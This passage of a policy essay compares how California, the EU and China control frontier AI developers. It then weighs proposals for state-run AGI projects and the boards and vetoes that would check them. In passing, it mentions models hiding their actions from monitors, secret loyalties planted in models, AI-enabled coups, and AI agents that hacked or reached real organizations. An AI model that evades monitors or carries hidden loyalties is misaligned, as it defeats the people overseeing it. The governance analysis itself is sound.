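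The Chinese state also owns parts of the industry. Funds belonging to several city governments have invested in Zhipu, the developer now known as Z.ai. In 2021, a state-owned entity took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. The state has mostly taken small stakes like this, which give officials a place on the board, in companies that distribute news and video, so they are good evidence of influence over content but weaker evidence of influence over research.

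### Who decides what Chinese laboratories train

Much less is public about training. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, who also runs DeepSeek. Alibaba and Moonshot have their own executives. The 2023 rules do not require a company to get approval before a training run. Founders and managers probably decide whether to start one, as they do in the United States.

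The Chinese government can still influence how companies train their models. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek ran into technical problems and went back to chips from the American company Nvidia. If the report is right, officials influenced an important technical choice, but the company could reverse it when it did not work.

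Beijing could probably stop a training run if it wanted to, though this is an inference from its power over companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. The government can also restrict a founder's travel and direct the supply of chips. It is much less certain that officials would know when to step in. China's published rules do not give them routine information about unreleased models, and the officials who understand political content may not understand a model that has learned to hide its actions from its monitors.

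China also has the weakest restraints on its officials. Its courts answer to the Communist Party, so a founder who thinks an order is wrong has nobody independent to appeal to. The officials who give such orders could demand that a powerful model serve the leadership, and the public might never find out.

The table compares what each government could do at the start of December 2026. It leaves out California's November proposals, which would add shutdown orders and limits on automated research.

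| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may order | Published safety rules, incident reports, risk summaries; a court can order changes | Documents, access for testing, safety measures, withdrawal of a model | Tests and filing before public release; limits on travel and foreign takeovers |
| Who enforces | Attorney general, through the courts | AI Office and European Commission | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
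| Staff | Unclear; the attorney general is adding AI experts | More than 125 in 2025; 38 added in 2026 | Not publicly known |
| Maximum fine for a frontier developer | $1 million per violation of SB 53 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Depends on the law violated |
| Used so far | Subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI | Binding information requests; inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic | Hundreds of filings, travel limits, Manus purchase blocked |
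| Models used only inside a company | Company's own risk summaries | Exempt unless the model escapes and affects the EU, on the Commission's reading | Exempt from the 2023 rules |
| Who can overrule the enforcer | State and federal courts; Congress by preemption | EU courts | Communist Party leadership |

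## Proposals for a state-run or state-owned AI project

California and the European Union leave private companies in charge of frontier models but restrict what they may do. Some proposals would instead have the state run the most advanced AI development, own part of the companies, or take over particular decisions. Nationalization usually means a government takes ownership of a company, but a government can also control a company without owning it, or own shares that carry no votes.

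### What each proposal would hand to the state

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast the largest transfer of control to government. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to persuade officials to act. The leading developers would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks no other arrangement could handle superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans.

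He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which companies build a system under contract and the government commands it. He does not expect the researchers to become civil servants. He does not specify who would lead the project, but suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials.

His forecast has had mixed success so far. AI agents hacked real organizations in 2026, which is close to one of the shocks he described. But the US government responded with a voluntary accord and a task force, and the companies stayed separate.

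In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data center companies through long-term contracts. Executive officials would set the goals and choose the contractors, but the companies, rather than a government laboratory, would train the models.

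In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require the Department of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent AI oversight. The plan's options would include "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Congress would choose among the options, so the bill itself would not nationalize anything. The bill would also create a testing program in the department and forbid developers to deploy an advanced model without taking part. It lapses when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

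Some proposals would divide control among several countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies form a partnership with companies to conduct the largest training runs. The partnership would be modeled on the F-35 fighter program, in which partner countries received different rights depending on what they contributed. Several governments would have to agree on major decisions, and companies would negotiate terms for access and profits. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 program became notorious for delays and overspending.

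Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. He ranks a purely national project first on security but last on avoiding an arms race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. These rankings are his own judgments, and he says the field has no consensus on them.

*An international project to develop AGI*, published by the research organization Forethought, includes a draft treaty. On the Forethought podcast, Rose Hadshar discussed a US-led coalition modeled on the satellite organization Intelsat. That coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon.

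In soft nationalization, a state controls a company through contracts, equity stakes, security rules or vetoes, without taking it over. This does not require a founding law or a single decision. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that by this definition the nationalization of AI has already begun. The Pentagon's attempt to change Anthropic's contract, the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and the delay of GPT-5.6 all fit the definition. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* noted in October that Emil Michael has also vowed to use export controls against AI developers that do not cooperate with the government. Executives still make most decisions under this arrangement but have to guess which ones officials will overrule.

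The table ranks the proposals roughly by how much they would move to the state. It includes two proposals for public ownership of shares.

| Proposal | What the state would gain | Who would make the main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | The merged research teams and their computing power | Government officials, with companies as contractors |
| Allied partnership | The largest training runs | Several governments together with companies |
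| US-China Commission's program | Influence through funding | Officials set goals; companies train the models |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Tests before deployment; options for more | Energy Department, then Congress |
| Soft nationalization | A say in particular decisions | Company leaders, unless officials intervene |
| 50% public stake | Half the shares | Depends on the votes attached to them |
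| 5% public stake | Part of the profits | Company leaders |

### Money without control

Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. Senior Trump administration officials have also held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

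At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for every American. The stake would give the public very little decision power, because the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint the company's directors. At Anthropic, even half of the Class A shares would carry about 25% of general votes, compared with 50.1% for the founders. Sanders's proposal would therefore give the government control only if the law also changed the companies' voting rules.

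Kalash warns that a state that owns part of a company may become less willing to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the public's 5% stake would lose $6.25 billion in value, more than 400 times the government's annual spending on CAISI. Officials who wanted to delay a model would have to explain that loss.

Kalash proposes holding any government stake in a public fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with limited or no voting rights. Companies would get no exemption from antitrust or liability law and no promise of a bailout. Under those rules, a 5% stake would be a fairly harmless way to share profits, but it would not change who makes decisions about training and release.

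Shortly after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, Altman wrote in an online session that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to SoylentNews, which drew on Fortune. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current path and that a close partnership between governments and developers was important. In the same session, a developer asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. Katherine Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said no, because "We control which models we deploy."

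In April, OpenAI published a 13-page plan that included a public wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies, to give every American a share in AI's growth. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Altman said at the time that no one person should make decisions that affect everybody. In October, he told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, according to The Information, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI.

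OpenAI's concrete proposals, including its June plan for a federal law, are more modest than these remarks and would leave release decisions with the company. Altman has not offered to hand OpenAI over to a government project, though he may sincerely think one would be better.

### What the Manhattan Project comparison leaves out

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The federal government supplied nearly everything except the scientific discoveries. It paid for the work, owned the plants and gave the project's head, General Leslie Groves, top priority for scarce materials. Contractors such as DuPont built and ran some of the plants, but they had no bomb of their own to sell, and the government was the only customer.

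| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Federal government | Investors, customers and large technology companies |
| Facilities | Government plants, often run by contractors | Private data centers |
| Experts | Scientists recruited for the war | Company employees, many of whom own shares |
| Product at the start | None | Models already on sale |
| Buyers | The military | The public, businesses and governments |

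At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of US economic output a year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts the equivalent today at about $100 billion, roughly the yearly investment then committed to Stargate, a private data center project that OpenAI helped launch. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon total $471 billion of computing over several years. Companies can therefore already pay for a project of that size without the state. Belfield thinks they probably couldn't pay for a trillion-dollar cluster of chips, so public money would matter much more at that scale.

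The state would also have to acquire what the companies own. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at recent valuations would cost about $3.25 trillion, nearly half of annual federal spending, and that excludes Google. The Constitution would require the government to pay that price, and the researchers could still resign. For reasons like these, Belfield considers full nationalization very unlikely and expects governments to prefer companies that take part willingly.

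This objection is weaker in an emergency. A government that believed a rival was months from superintelligence might accept the price and the lawsuits. It could also avoid most of the cost. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the president take over so much computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their offices and shares but could no longer compete. Lawyers dispute whether the Act gives the president this power.

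The Singaporean economist Taimur Baig and the former International Monetary Fund economist Anthony Annett argued for nationalizing parts of the AI industry, on the grounds that states already control nuclear technology. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* raised a different objection, that uranium can be kept under guard but AI has already spread to millions of laptops. That is true of older and open models, but the weights of an unreleased frontier model are stored in a few data centers, which a state could guard. The article accepts that the nuclear comparison fits these models better than the rest of the industry.

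The comparison with the Manhattan Project is most useful as a warning about slow starts and secrecy. Aschenbrenner recounts that Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 about a possible atomic bomb, but the full project began only in December 1941. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant. Once the work was under way, almost nobody could question it. Most of Congress did not know about it, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI project should not repeat this.

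### The case for one project

A single project would be easier to defend against spies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Belfield noted that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which would protect against criminal groups and disloyal staff. A state project could vet researchers thoroughly and guard the data centers.

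A single national project would also ease the pressure that makes companies like Anthropic unwilling to slow down alone. If all the leading American researchers worked for one project, its head could delay a training run by three months without losing customers to a domestic competitor.

Aschenbrenner's main political argument is that a chief executive or nonprofit board could not legitimately command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, while OpenAI's governance structure "collapsed the first time" anyone tested it. He adds that the United States does not control nuclear weapons by giving several companies their own.

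Part of this argument is inconsistent with Aschenbrenner's own fear that a chief executive with an AI workforce could overthrow the government without employees' help. A president with superintelligence might not need officers either, in which case their refusal would no longer restrain him. Nuclear weapons never replaced people in this way because they cannot collect taxes, run a ministry or arrest opponents.

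### The case against one project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines each of these claims. Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be harmful overall because it would concentrate too much power. They also wrote the report on AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden, so the two works are not independent evidence for that danger.

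A single project would have fewer buildings and systems to secure, but rivals would concentrate their spies on it and might attack sooner. One theft could give away the country's best work. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason why the government could not help protect several companies instead. State employees also make mistakes. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI's test agents reached real people and organizations, as the companies' agents had.

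A single project would lose some of the benefits of competition. Rival companies examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell good AI to the rest of the world as soon as they can. If only one project had the best models, it would have little reason to sell them. Fewer outside experts would be able to recognize a secret loyalty in a model, and fewer people would have an interest in exposing one.

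Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues on broader economic grounds that markets reveal which ideas work, while government ownership would make officials choose which companies and technical methods to support. He opposes small government stakes as well as full ownership, and would address the risks through general taxes and regulation. His case is most convincing for the thousands of businesses that build products on existing models, and less so at the frontier, where high costs have already left only a few competitors.

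Hadshar and Davidson write that combining all American chips in one project could lengthen the US lead, but that China might respond with its own centralized project, more theft, or a blockade of Taiwan, where a single company makes most of the world's advanced chips. Politicians who had justified the project as part of a race would then find it harder to order a pause.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, doubt that rivals would wait quietly while one country built a decisive advantage. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state can sabotage another's attempt to dominate through AI. A visible national project in the desert would be an obvious target. However, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out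 that such a standoff is stable only if states can see each other's progress and interfere with it, and neither ability is certain to last.

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare a US national project with continued light regulation. They expect the project to reduce misuse by criminals and terrorists, leave the risk of losing control of AI high, and raise the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime from medium to high. They prefer an international system that could halt frontier development.

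Barnett and Scher join Hadshar and Davidson in opposing a national project, though their main fears differ. Barnett and Scher think human extinction is a likely outcome of the present course. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, so they give more weight to the danger of dictatorship. Someone can therefore oppose a national project without deciding which danger is greater.

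Events in 2026 strengthened the case both for and against a single state-run project. Hadshar and Davidson assumed that the government could feasibly regulate the race between companies, but by December it still had no federal law for doing so, which makes having separate companies look more dangerous than the two expected. However, the administration also punished Anthropic for insisting on two contract terms. A single project would have given the same officials every frontier model in the country, with no competing supplier and no company in Anthropic's position that could sue.

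### Counting the people who must agree

The number of people who must agree depends on the decision. Suppose there are three possible arrangements. In the first, four private developers each have a chief executive who can decide alone. In the second, there is a single project, and the president decides alone. In the third, a single project needs the consent of the president, an independent safety board and a council of allied governments to start a large training run, but any one of them can stop the run. Changing whom the project's models obey also requires an act of Congress.

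| Decision | Four private developers | One project under the president | One project with a board, Congress and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a reckless training run | Any 1 of 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Stop all frontier training | All 4 | 1 | Any 1 of 3 |
| Make every frontier model obey one group | All 4 | 1 | 4 |

The table omits courts because they rule only after someone sues. They could still overturn an unlawful decision if the plaintiff knew about it.

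Suppose further that each person or body has a 10% chance of approving a reckless run, whatever the others do. With four developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The chance is 10% if the president decides alone, and 0.1³, or 0.1%, if three consents are required. On the same assumption, an attempt to make every frontier model obey one group has a 10% chance of approval if the president decides alone, but 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, if all four developers must agree.

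Private competition therefore protects badly against one careless company but quite well against one group capturing everything. An unchecked state project does the reverse. The third arrangement protects well against both, but only if its members really are independent. If the president can dismiss the board at will, a reckless run needs the independent consent of only two parties instead of three, and its chance rises to 1%. If the allies are also afraid to refuse because they depend on American troops, the chance returns to 10%.

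Private developers are not fully independent either, because they share suppliers and one government can put pressure on all of them. If one company pulled far ahead, the refusal of the other three would matter much less. None of these arrangements covers Chinese developers.

### Safeguards that would have to come first

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed design for a cautious state project. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority over the project's riskiest steps. Researchers would have to present evidence of safety before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using it internally, and before giving it new permissions. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step.

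Stopping a training run would be much easier. Any member of the technical staff could halt one at once, though longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt alone. This asymmetry improves on the companies' rules, under which a chief executive can usually approve a risk that employees oppose.

One of her models for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. If an AI board of five needed four votes to approve a run, at least one member from outside the largest party would have to agree.

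The rule would have little effect if a president could replace that person. In June 2025, Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another body that Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model. The White House also removed Collin Burns from CAISI after four days. Board members would need fixed terms that courts would enforce, and a vacancy should not make approval easier.

Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the scope of her paper. The board she proposes would judge technical safety and have no say over strategic uses of AI. It could certify that a model reliably follows instructions even while the president was instructing that model to spy on opponents. A separate body would have to check the models for secret loyalties and should report directly to Congress, including members of the opposition.

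The project should also have as little power as its task allows. Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting it to the first stage of training and to safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. A law could bar it from political lobbying or investing in media companies. But a state project would share its models only as long as its leaders kept the policy, whereas competing companies sell theirs because they need customers. Hadshar and Davidson have not found a convincing answer to what would stop the project from ignoring such rules once it had enormous power.

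Allies in a US-led AI project would need more than a promise from Washington, and keeping control of something essential to the project may give them some protection. Under the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against others without each other's consent. Three years later, an American law cut Britain off from most of the research it had helped to start. In an AI project, allies could have leverage through the chip supply. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips, so their governments could refuse further supplies if Washington broke the agreement. This leverage would shrink as the United States built its own factories, and it would have little effect on the use of chips already in American data centers.

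These safeguards would have to be in place before the developers merged. Today, Congress can refuse to fund a project, researchers can choose another employer, and the companies can go to court. A merger would immediately weaken the last two checks. At the end of 2026, the United States has neither the independent board nor the outside inspectors that such a project would need. Transferring control now would mostly give the companies' power to the president and the officials around him.

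Hadshar and Davidson also mention a way to gain some control without a merger: several developers could stay in business, but a central body would have to approve the training of any significantly more capable model. Both the company and the body would then have to consent before a reckless run could start. The body could stop all frontier training by itself. Making every model obey one group would still require all four companies to give in.

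Such a body could abuse its veto, for instance by approving only companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting refusals to published safety grounds, requiring written reasons and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. The body would also need many more experts than CAISI has, though far fewer than it would need to build the models itself.
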